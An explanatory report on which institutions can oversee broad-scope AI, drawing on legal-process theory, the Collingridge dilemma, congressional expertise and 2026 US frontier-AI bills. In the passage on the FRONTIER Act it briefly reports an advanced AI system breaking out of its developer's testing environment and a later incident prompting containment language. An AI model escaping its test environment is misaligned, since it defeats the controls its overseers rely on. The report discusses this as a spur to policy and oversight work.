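# Can legislatures, courts and international bodies oversee broad-scope AI?

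## Institutional competence and the problem of broad-scope AI

Broad-scope AI is AI that people can use for many tasks across many fields. The same system may draft a contract, write software and explain the results of a blood test. Lawmakers call the models underneath such systems "general-purpose" models, or "frontier" models when they are among the most capable of their time. Older AI products mostly had one job, such as playing chess or reading mammograms, and if one needed an overseer, the choice was usually obvious.

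Several institutions could oversee broad-scope AI, but none is the obvious choice. An elected legislature passes statutes and can delegate some of its power to a specialist agency, which writes detailed rules and checks that firms follow them. A court decides disputes that parties bring to it, and its reasons guide later cases. An international body sets standards, gathers information or carries out inspections, using powers that states have agreed to give it.

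Critics say that legislators do not understand the technology, that judges see only the dispute in front of them, and that international bodies cannot force an unwilling state to act. How much these complaints matter depends on the kind of decision and on who else could make it.

### Who should decide

Institutional competence is how well an institution's knowledge, procedures, powers and legitimacy suit it to making a given kind of decision. The idea comes from American public law. Eskridge and Frickey (1994), in *The Making of The Legal Process*, trace it to Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard professor who became a Supreme Court justice. Earlier justices had argued that legislatures, not courts, should choose social policy. Frankfurter extended this into a general claim that each organ of government has its own competence, so governing well means working out who should decide as well as what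 to decide. His student Henry Hart, with Albert Sacks, built the idea into teaching materials called *The Legal Process*. Their "tentative edition" dates from 1958, and no publisher printed it until 1994, but by then it had given its name to a school of legal thought.

Hart liked to start his students on an 1854 case about a railway's liability for goods in storage after a journey. The class followed that question through private business practice, judge-made law, statute and finally agency regulation. Walter Gellhorn, who worked with Hart on an early version of the exercise, thought it showed how poorly equipped judges were to collect the social and economic facts behind a policy. A legislature could investigate, appoint commissions and choose from a wider range of sanctions. In Hart's own division of labour, courts reason from existing statutes and precedents, while legislatures establish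 facts about society and base general rules on them. Agencies can investigate as widely as a legislature while taking one problem at a time, as a court does.

The scheme fell abruptly from favour in the early 1970s, as Kennedy (2022) recounts in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*. One criticism was that the 1958 materials did not discuss *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation four years earlier, an omission that the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Process* points out. The criticism is fair, since settling who decides leaves open what a just decision would be. It applies less to the more modest use of the idea to predict the kinds of mistake a given body will make.

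Neil Komesar argued in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that choosing an institution matters as much as choosing a goal. He held that the market, the political process and the courts are all badly flawed, so an institution's failings count against it only where some available alternative would do better. Shaffer (2013), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, adds that anyone who wants politicians to correct a market, or wants to leave a matter to the market, must examine the defects of both with equal care. Komesar called the failure to do so "single institutionalism". According to a review of *Imperfect Alternatives*, his example was Richard Posner, the judge and scholar of law and economics, whose account of the common law closely examined how well markets work but neglected the alternatives.

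Komesar attributes the flaws of institutions to who is able to take part in them. Well-organised groups lobby legislators, lawsuits take time and money, and in markets the better-informed side gets the better bargain. The resulting bias can favour a concentrated few or a majority that ignores how its choices harm other people. AI developers are a clear example of a concentrated few, since they are a handful of firms with a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has rather little.

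Shaffer reports objections that the method focuses too narrowly on incentives and involves too many variables to handle. He responds by calling for evidence about how real institutions behave in particular settings, without which he says the comparison is empty.

The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that if nobody works out how democratic regulation would operate in practice, private companies will most likely govern AI themselves. It cites the body that Facebook set up to rule on content, often called its "Supreme Court". The alternative to a slow legislature may therefore be a company's own policy rather than a wise regulator.

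### One model and many regulators

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model beat competitors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark, with gains in software engineering and scientific research. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Fable 5 was the "same underlying model" as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had earlier kept from the public because of its capacity for harm. Mythos led its class in hacking, according to CyberScoop. The two products differ in their safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets a version with some of those safeguards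 lifted.

A member of the public can also ask such a model about chest pain. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that, across a range of scenarios, two popular chatbot models readily behaved like clinical decision-support devices, the software that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any language model for that purpose.

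The gap comes from how the law defines a medical device. The FDA oversees a generative AI product only if it meets the statutory definition, and the agency gives heavy weight to the product's intended use. As an article in the National Law Review explains, even if a company knows that people consult its chatbot about their health, the FDA cannot treat the chatbot as a device unless the company promotes or encourages that use. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health already meets the definition, because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should intervene. If they are right, the agency gains authority over ChatGPT Health but not over the general model beneath it, which answers many of the same questions under another name.

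Broad-scope models can be hard to assess even when they fall under a regulator's authority. Digital Health Insights quotes an FDA paper acknowledging that methods for evaluating software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, since nobody can test every question a patient might type. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* discusses a similar problem under European device law, where a provider has to make claims about a system's safety in one medical task even though somebody else built the system for no particular task.

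The model's other uses get even less oversight. The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for computer code, and criminal law applies to a hacker only once there is a crime to prosecute. Health regulators oversee the model's use in diagnosis and the police investigate its use in hacking, but neither is in charge of the training that made both possible. For now, the company that built the model decides where to draw the line between the two uses.

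Some scholars think this picture is exaggerated. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, observes that space travel and the early internet opened areas where no law applied, whereas AI mostly speeds up and alters activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. The Knight Institute essay likewise compares AI to electricity or the transistor, a "general-purpose technology" that always operates in a particular setting, and puts more weight on the setting than on the technology. Both have a point, since when a hospital relies on a careless diagnosis, its usual regulators can deal with it. But a flaw introduced during training appears in every setting at once, and a hospital inspector can neither find it nor order a repair.

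### Four sources of strain

Regulators organised by industry find broad-scope AI hard to oversee because of its breadth. Other features of the technology cause problems for institutions of every kind. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) described most of these features before the current generation of models existed.

AI changes quickly. Scherer noted that the dominant approaches had shifted repeatedly over six decades, so experts on today's systems may struggle to judge future ones. When a technology is young, the people developing it may also be the only ones able to assess its risks, and private employers pay a premium to keep them.

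Opacity also makes AI hard to oversee. Mechanics and parts makers understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together, but much AI software is proprietary and hard to reverse-engineer. Even a system's designers may not foresee what it will do. Scherer's example is C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples and found, contrary to prevailing medical opinion, that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the tumour cells did. A harmful surprise would be just as hard to anticipate, and a court would have to decide whether anyone should have foreseen it.

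Lastly, the effects cross borders. A model trained in one country has users in many others, and Scherer expected some firms to move development abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive.

### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time governments know what harm the technology does, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains both halves of the dilemma. A new technology's effects show only after firms have built it into products and people have adjusted their habits around it. Meanwhile, it acquires owners, workers and customers who will resist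 restrictions.

Governments have controlled some new technologies, so the dilemma is not literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they managed some well because the danger came by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. The dangers of civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to calculate, but control was strong, with relatively few facilities or standard designs, competent operators, several layers of backup and almost no political opposition to strict safety. The article lists AI among what it calls weakly defined technologies, which are some of the hardest to control. Their risks vary so much between uses that they remain poorly understood, and a rule aimed at the technology as a whole is likely to cover the wrong things or be easy to evade.

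*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable; he favoured controls that adapt as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keeping regulation flexible and forecasting a technology's possible futures as early as possible. Flexible regulation requires a body that can revise rules quickly, and forecasts help only if the body using them can tell good ones from bad.

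The "pacing problem" is the tendency of legal institutions to fall behind technological change because legislatures deadlock, agencies must follow long procedures before they issue a rule, and lawsuits take years. Technology may therefore outgrow the rules that apply to it, or spread where there are none. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding Collingridge's dilemma. It also cites the observation that generative AI spread faster than policy, with many of its risks becoming apparent only after wide deployment.

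The Technology Liberation Front blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) suggests that the Collingridge dilemma is in a sense the pacing problem restated. The two overlap but call for different remedies. Legislating faster would not help a parliament know what to enact in a technology's first years, and foreseeing the technology's harms would not necessarily prevent years of deadlock.

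### Scherer's comparison

Scherer, a practising lawyer, could find no earlier scholarship that asked which type of government institution was best equipped to deal with AI, and his article is the first to state the question in full. He compared national legislatures, agencies and tort courts, which hear civil suits for compensation after an injury. Much of the comparison concerns whether an institution acts before harm occurs (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*).

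Legislatures, in his account, should set the goals, because how much risk the public will bear is a question of values and elected members have the best claim to answer it. Legislators lack expertise but can delegate to agencies, which should supply the substance of the rules because they can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before harm occurs. Courts should assign responsibility after it has occurred. He combined the three roles in a proposal for a new agency that would certify AI systems, with lighter liability for those that passed.

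Scherer qualified this allocation heavily. Courts and legislatures can also consult experts. An agency's advantage in expertise may shrink when the technology is new, and its rules may arrive after a product has already done harm or gone out of use. Wealthy firms have more influence than anyone else in all three settings, and he declined to say which is most affected. He discussed international bodies only in a footnote, where he cited the failures of the Doha trade round and the Copenhagen climate conference as signs that a comprehensive AI treaty would be exceedingly difficult to negotiate. He thought the prospects for such a treaty were remote unless national systems came first or a strong consensus formed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk.

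Scherer's article has aged in its heavy emphasis on how easily scattered individuals could build AI without visible facilities or a shared organisation. As an illustration, he counted the changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, on one day in April 2015 and found nineteen, made by nine users in at least four countries. On this view, a regulator of AI might have to find somebody in a dorm room, whereas regulators of nuclear plants had always known where to look.

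Frontier development now needs vast data centres that only a few firms can pay for. Scherer anticipated this possibility. He cited Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind for $500 million in 2014, and reasoned that if computing power proved crucial, governments and large corporations might for many years be the only ones able to build the strongest systems. Computing power did prove crucial, which weakens one of his main reasons for doubting *ex ante* regulation, because officials can identify the developers and locate the data centres. In this respect frontier AI has become more like nuclear power, though without the broad political agreement on strict control. The same concentration worsens the knowledge problem, since many of the people who best understand these models work for the firms that sell them. Development also remains scattered downstream, where anyone may adapt a model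 that its developer has published for download.

### Five tests

This report compares institutions using five tests. Knowledge is an institution's ability to find out what an AI system does and assess the findings, using its own staff or outsiders it has reason to trust. Speed is how quickly it can make a binding decision after noticing a problem, and revise that decision when the facts change. An institution has reach if its authority extends to the uses, firms and countries where the effects arise; the FDA's trouble with general chatbots is mainly a lack of reach. Power to enforce is the ability to make a developer or a state comply when complying is against its interests. Legitimacy is whether the people subject to a decision have good reason to accept it, because they elected those who made it, the procedure was fair, or their government consented.

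Under Komesar's rule, a poor result on any of these criteria matters only in comparison with the other bodies available, including the companies themselves. Improving one result can also worsen another. Scherer observes that an agency's independence from electoral politics lets it rely on expertise but also exposes it to the charge of being undemocratic.

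## What legislators know about AI and where they learn it

Critics of legislatures usually begin by arguing that good AI rules require technical understanding, which few legislators or their staff have. Neutral advisers could fill this gap, but the US Congress closed its main office for technical advice in 1995, and many of the people now offering to explain AI to members work for companies with a stake in the rules. The critics conclude that the rules will be badly designed or will suit the industry.

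Most of the evidence comes from Congress. In a parliamentary system, ministers and their civil servants draft most legislation. Members of Congress and their staff write much more of it themselves, so gaps in their knowledge matter more.

### How much a legislator needs to know

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, regards it as a legislature of amateurs but doesn't mean this as an insult. He says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that voters are supposed to send people from different backgrounds to represent different communities. If a legislature's main job is to set goals, as Scherer thought, its members don't need training in machine learning to do it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, argued in a letter that Congress can act before experts have settled their disputes about timelines and probabilities. His office publicised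 the letter in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

But statutes contain details as well as goals, and mistakes in the details are expensive. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), a report from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, describes several. A 2009 law promoted digital medical records but did not address how to move them between hospitals, which slowed a $30 billion programme. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors along the border. Boeing built it without adequate testing, and it did not work properly. Signs of trouble had appeared by 2007, but Congress seems to have relied on Boeing's testimony that the technology was proven.

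In both cases Congress needed someone to ask a fairly simple question, such as how a patient's file would follow the patient or what tests the fence had passed. An engineer is more likely to ask, but a well-briefed generalist could. Transformer sets about the same standard for legislators, which is enough literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

The Brennan Center also cites research suggesting that knowledge helps bills advance. In one study, bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. This is weak evidence, since sponsors with good staff and a serious chance of passing their bills probably cite more research anyway. A bill's passage also doesn't show that the law worked.

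### What members and their staff know

When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before Congress in 2018, many viewers concluded from the questions that members did not understand his company. Graves and Schuman (2018), in *The Decline of Congressional Expertise Explained in 10 Charts*, noted that that year's Congress had twice as many talk-radio hosts as scientists. At an early Senate hearing on generative AI in 2023, Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, agreed that guardrails were a good idea. "But what does that mean? I don't know," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve*. Staff are often no better informed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that they come to him knowing little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

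Some critics think members of Congress should at least use AI. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, report the view that politicians who do not use AI cannot grasp how quickly it is changing. Regular use would help with that, but a senator would not learn from it how a developer tests a model before release, or whether the tests are any good.

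A few members know far more. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video-game company. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning while serving in the House. Bill Foster of Illinois was a particle physicist. In June 2026 Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, released a nearly 270-page draft framework for frontier models.

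Most legislators follow colleagues who specialise, and the committee system exists partly to make this possible, so Congress does not need all 535 members to understand machine learning. Broad-scope AI strains this arrangement because, as Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland points out in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), it touches every standing committee in the Senate. A member who understands machine learning is of limited use to committees they do not sit on.

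Members therefore depend on staff, and there are far fewer of them than there used to be. The counts below come from Graves and Schuman, who were campaigning for more resources for Congress but took their data from the Brookings Institution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes briefings for members.

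| Staff | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All standing committees | 1979–2015 | down 38% (1,361 posts) |
| GAO | 1979–2015 | down 44% (2,314 posts) |
| CRS | 1979–2015 | down 28% (238 posts) |
| House Energy and Commerce Committee | 1981–2015 | from 151 to 83 |
| Senate Commerce Committee | 1979–2015 | from 96 to 64 |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | 1979–2015 | from 223 to 91 |

The Brennan Center finds that CRS lost more than 27% of its staff between 1994 and 2015. Almost all of its decline since 1979 must therefore have come after 1994, when Congress began cutting its own budget. Most of GAO's decline also came after 1994. Congress chose to make these cuts and could reverse them. The figures are more than a decade old, and GAO has recovered slightly since, to about 3,170 employees in 2020.

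The best-known survey on the subject dates from 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and concerned policy in general. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, asked senior staff about their resources. Access to high-quality, non-partisan policy expertise was "very important" to 81% of them, but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. The 57-point gap probably overstates the problem, since people in most workplaces would like more help than they get. Only 6% were very satisfied with the time and resources that members had to consider policy. This less famous result may be more worrying, because better briefings are little use to members who have no time to read them.

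Low pay makes it hard for Congress to hire specialists. Graves and Schuman put the median salary of a lawyer working in the House in 2015 at $56,000, a fraction of what private firms in Washington offered. AI companies offer salaries and stock that are even further beyond what Congress could match.

### Learning from companies and fellows

Legislators also learn about AI from company lobbyists, who explain the subject as well as apply pressure. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6 million. Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, so their totals overstate what they spent on it. Many lobbyists used to work for congressional committees and know how to give a busy office a clear explanation when it needs one.

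Much of what companies tell legislators may be true, and a legislature that refused to listen would be worse informed. The danger is what a company leaves out. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but also has a large commercial interest in the rules on selling them abroad. Rivals can correct each other to some extent. For example, Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia has argued against them. This doesn't protect legislators on questions where the companies' interests coincide.

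Advice from outside the industry can also be one-sided. The privacy association IAPP reported that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for lawmakers on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI before the 2026 midterm elections. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about them, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same risks.

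When the parties choose their own experts, they tend to choose opposing ones. At a 2017 House hearing on climate change, the majority called three witnesses who doubted the scientific consensus, and a Democratic staffer told the Brennan Center that his side responded by looking for the loudest opponent it could find. Congress's own agencies avoid much of this partisanship. In one study cited by the Brennan Center, staff from both parties trusted these agencies, and even the most ideological staffers trusted them twice as much as outside groups that shared their politics.

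Fellowships bring technical expertise into government. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends people with AI expertise to Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career conservative staff and helps run a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics object that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, particularly if fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on fellows when it could hire its own experts.

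### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and for more than two decades the office studied the likely effects of new technologies for members of both parties.

A study usually began when a committee chair asked for one. The request went to the Technology Assessment Board, made up of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. If the board approved, OTA assembled a project team and a panel of outside advisers from industry, universities and elsewhere. The panel criticised the work in progress, but OTA's staff wrote the report and were responsible for it. Reports generally laid out options and their probable consequences and left the choice to members. Once the board had cleared a report for release, the committee received the full text and every member of Congress could read a summary.

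OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years. They ranged from quick responses to long assessments that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. During the debates over the Clean Air Act in the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and helped two committees model what different provisions would do. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who sat on OTA's board, called it "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress".

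Critics complained that the Office of Technology Assessment was slow. A full assessment often took 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had already decided. This is a serious objection for AI. A two-year study that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would have reached its committee in late 2024, several months after a group of senators had published the results of their own inquiry.

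Congress closed OTA only partly because it was slow. Some Republicans had distrusted the office since the 1980s, when its reports questioned Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. After the party won both chambers in 1994, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted a smaller government, and Congress started by cutting its own operations. It ended OTA's funding but never repealed the 1972 statute. The House had changed hands for the first time in forty years, so the committee chairs who had been OTA's main users in the House all lost their posts at once, which may help explain why it had too few defenders.

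Closing OTA saved only $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025.

### Replacements in Washington, Berlin and London

The Government Accountability Office set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 to take on the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The team grew from 49 people to 157 by August 2023, slightly more than OTA's permanent staff when it closed. It produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers between 2019 and 2022. Congress has therefore rebuilt more of its technical capacity than OTA's abolition and the staffing losses up to 2015 suggest.

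Kosar nevertheless calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. It belongs to an audit agency, spends part of its time overseeing federal science programmes, and has no bipartisan board of members to choose its subjects. Committees also need advice, as well as written reports, while they draft bills. The National Academy of Public Administration, in a report quoted by the Brennan Center, found that Congress still lacked consultative support, medium-term technical studies and help in reaching outside experts.

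Germany kept its equivalent, the Office of Technology Assessment, which has served the Bundestag, the German parliament, since 1990. A research institute runs the office under contract, and a parliamentary committee decides what it studies. The office published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched, so technology assessment can be fast when a legislature wants a first account of something new. It is harder to judge from this case whether such studies improve legislation, because Germany's main rules on AI came from the European Union.

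Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989 and is best known for briefings a few pages long. Outside experts review them, and doctoral students on short placements write many of them. Short briefings suit a parliament that spends most of its time scrutinising bills that ministers have already drafted. The British state's deepest expertise on frontier models is in the AI Security Institute, which is exempt from the usual civil-service pay limits. The institute is part of a government department, so it makes ministers less dependent on the companies for expertise, but Parliament still has to rely on ministers.

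On 29 October 2026 five House members, among them Beyer, Foster and Obernolte, led a bipartisan proposal for a new Congressional Office of Technology (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The members with the most technical training evidently do not think their own knowledge is enough. The proposal is the latest of several attempts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Zach Graves, who has long campaigned for a revival, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year and would have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s.

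Money is a minor obstacle at that scale. Kosar points out that Congress can set the size and budget of its support agencies as it likes, but that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes the difficulty to members' habits, and argues that a new office will last only if members start bringing it questions early and continue to do so.

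### Technical laws by non-technical people

Legislators who know little about a technical subject do not always write bad law. Members of Congress knew little atmospheric chemistry when they amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, but they had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise them. Few could have explained how a chip factory works when they passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises such factories, in 2022. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* notes that lawmakers had spent years refining semiconductor legislation, whereas AI, in the words of the Republican senator Todd Young, "hit most of us like a big bang". Young had learned about AI's effect on warfare from a meeting with the head of the Marine Corps.

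Outsiders also catch some mistakes. A bipartisan draft bill in 2016 would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption, which protects messages from interception. Privacy experts widely criticised it, and it never became law.

Congress has failed to legislate on digital technology more often than it has passed bad laws. It has passed no general privacy law and has not modernised the rules for online platforms. Lack of knowledge contributes, because a member who cannot assess a lobbyist's warning about unintended consequences has a reason to wait. Party divisions and the filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority block most bills, would also delay a well-informed Congress. Delay may benefit companies as much as a law written in their favour would, so the small number of bad laws is only partly reassuring.

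### The closed forums of 2023

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a series of "insight forums" to teach senators about AI quickly and supplement ordinary committee hearings (APS News, *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development*, 2023). The nine forums that took place were all closed to the press and public. In the forums and other private meetings, Schumer's bipartisan working group heard from more than 170 people over almost a year, including technology executives, academics and civil rights leaders (Fortune, 2024).

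Private meetings can help senators learn, because senators can ask basic questions without being shown on the news and witnesses can speak more freely. But outsiders cannot hear and correct false claims. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that executives received extraordinary access to senators and that the Senate has released no full record of the discussions. They run an AI policy organisation that asked Schumer in 2023 to open the meetings.

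After a year of meetings, the Senate AI Working Group published a "roadmap" in May 2024. The group called for new funding, urged committees to keep seeking outside advice, and asked the executive branch to share the results of its AI studies. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that the roadmap contained little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data then stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them.

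The history of social media counts against that explanation. Congress questioned Facebook in public in 2018, with heavy press coverage, and still passed no privacy law. Open hearings make it easier to check what witnesses tell senators, but they do not seem to be enough to produce a law.

### The dispute over a select committee

In autumn 2026 the debate turned to whether the Senate needs a new committee. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee on AI because, he argued, Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A select committee concentrates on one subject that cuts across the fields of the permanent standing committees. It usually investigates and makes recommendations, while the standing committees continue to handle bills in their own fields.

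Gallego's version would have leaders from both parties, a duty to recommend legislation, and the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Subpoenas would do most to change where senators get their information. Gallego's office linked his letter to press reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that companies were rushing to build self-improving AI. Senators now learn of such worries from newspapers, former employees, or whatever companies choose to disclose. With subpoenas, the committee could demand internal test results and question the people who ran the tests, though it would still need staff who could understand the results.

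Democrats won both chambers in November, and the proposal became part of a leadership contest when Van Hollen challenged Schumer for majority leader. In a letter to both men on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained that the Senate was acting too slowly (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper 2026). He asked them to consider a select committee with the power and resources to keep up with AI while complementing the existing committees. He also wrote that the committee would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. That may be good electoral advice, but it is a poor way to start a body that both parties are supposed to believe. In 2023 the Brennan Center had recommended AI as a starting point for neutral advice because the parties had not yet taken sides on it.

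Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House and Senate committee, which Congress once used for atomic energy. The committee would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation, while existing committees would get stronger oversight powers. He also wants to restore OTA. His proposal comes closest of those in the contest to addressing the complaint about legislators' knowledge, because it would add permanent technical staff as well as another group of senators. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an agenda that would be ready in January. Schumer's approach avoids the delay of setting up and staffing a new committee, but it leaves AI divided among the existing ones.

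The Associated Press described the disagreement as one about how to establish guardrails quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). A new committee may not be the fastest route, because a resolution to create one can be filibustered. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats.

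## Writing statutes for a technology that keeps changing

A better-informed Congress would still have to agree on a text. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows a selection of federal AI bills, and in August it listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Hardly anyone in either party defends this conduct, and members of Congress can vote to ban it without knowing how image generators work.

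Writing a law on frontier models takes more technical knowledge. Legislators also have to decide who will hold power over a very rich industry, and the 2026 bills suggest that this has been harder.

### The federal bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan published their June framework, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that most of the draft's rules for frontier models came from state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers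 would report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Licensed private auditors would inspect the largest developers every six months, and fines could reach $1 million a day.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked the education provisions but feared that the audits would expose trade secrets. Safety groups mostly objected to a clause that overrode state laws.

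Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, who had criticised the draft, praised the bill's narrower override of state law and its auditing provisions in a statement that Capitol Releases published. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports state AI laws, wanted further changes. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no route for reporting violations.

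AI incidents outpaced the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, noted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by late August, when the bill was a month old, another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

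On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a stricter bill, the SAFE AI Act, and a full discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff proposed a third, the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The first row of the table shows the June draft for contrast.

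| Proposal | Who examines the models or the developer | Main control | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed private auditors | Published safety plans, audits and fines | Three-year ban on state laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws survive |
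| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before release | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and power to block release | Stronger laws survive |

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

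### The quarrel over preemption

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans later dropped another block on state laws from a defence bill. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, which also describes a $150 million lobbying war over the question.

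As a compromise, the June draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but still let them regulate how people use or sell the models. Development is hard to separate from use and sale. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law. If the law governs how a company offers the chatbot to the public, it probably survives, but if it requires changes to how the company trains or tests the model before release, a court might say that it regulates development.

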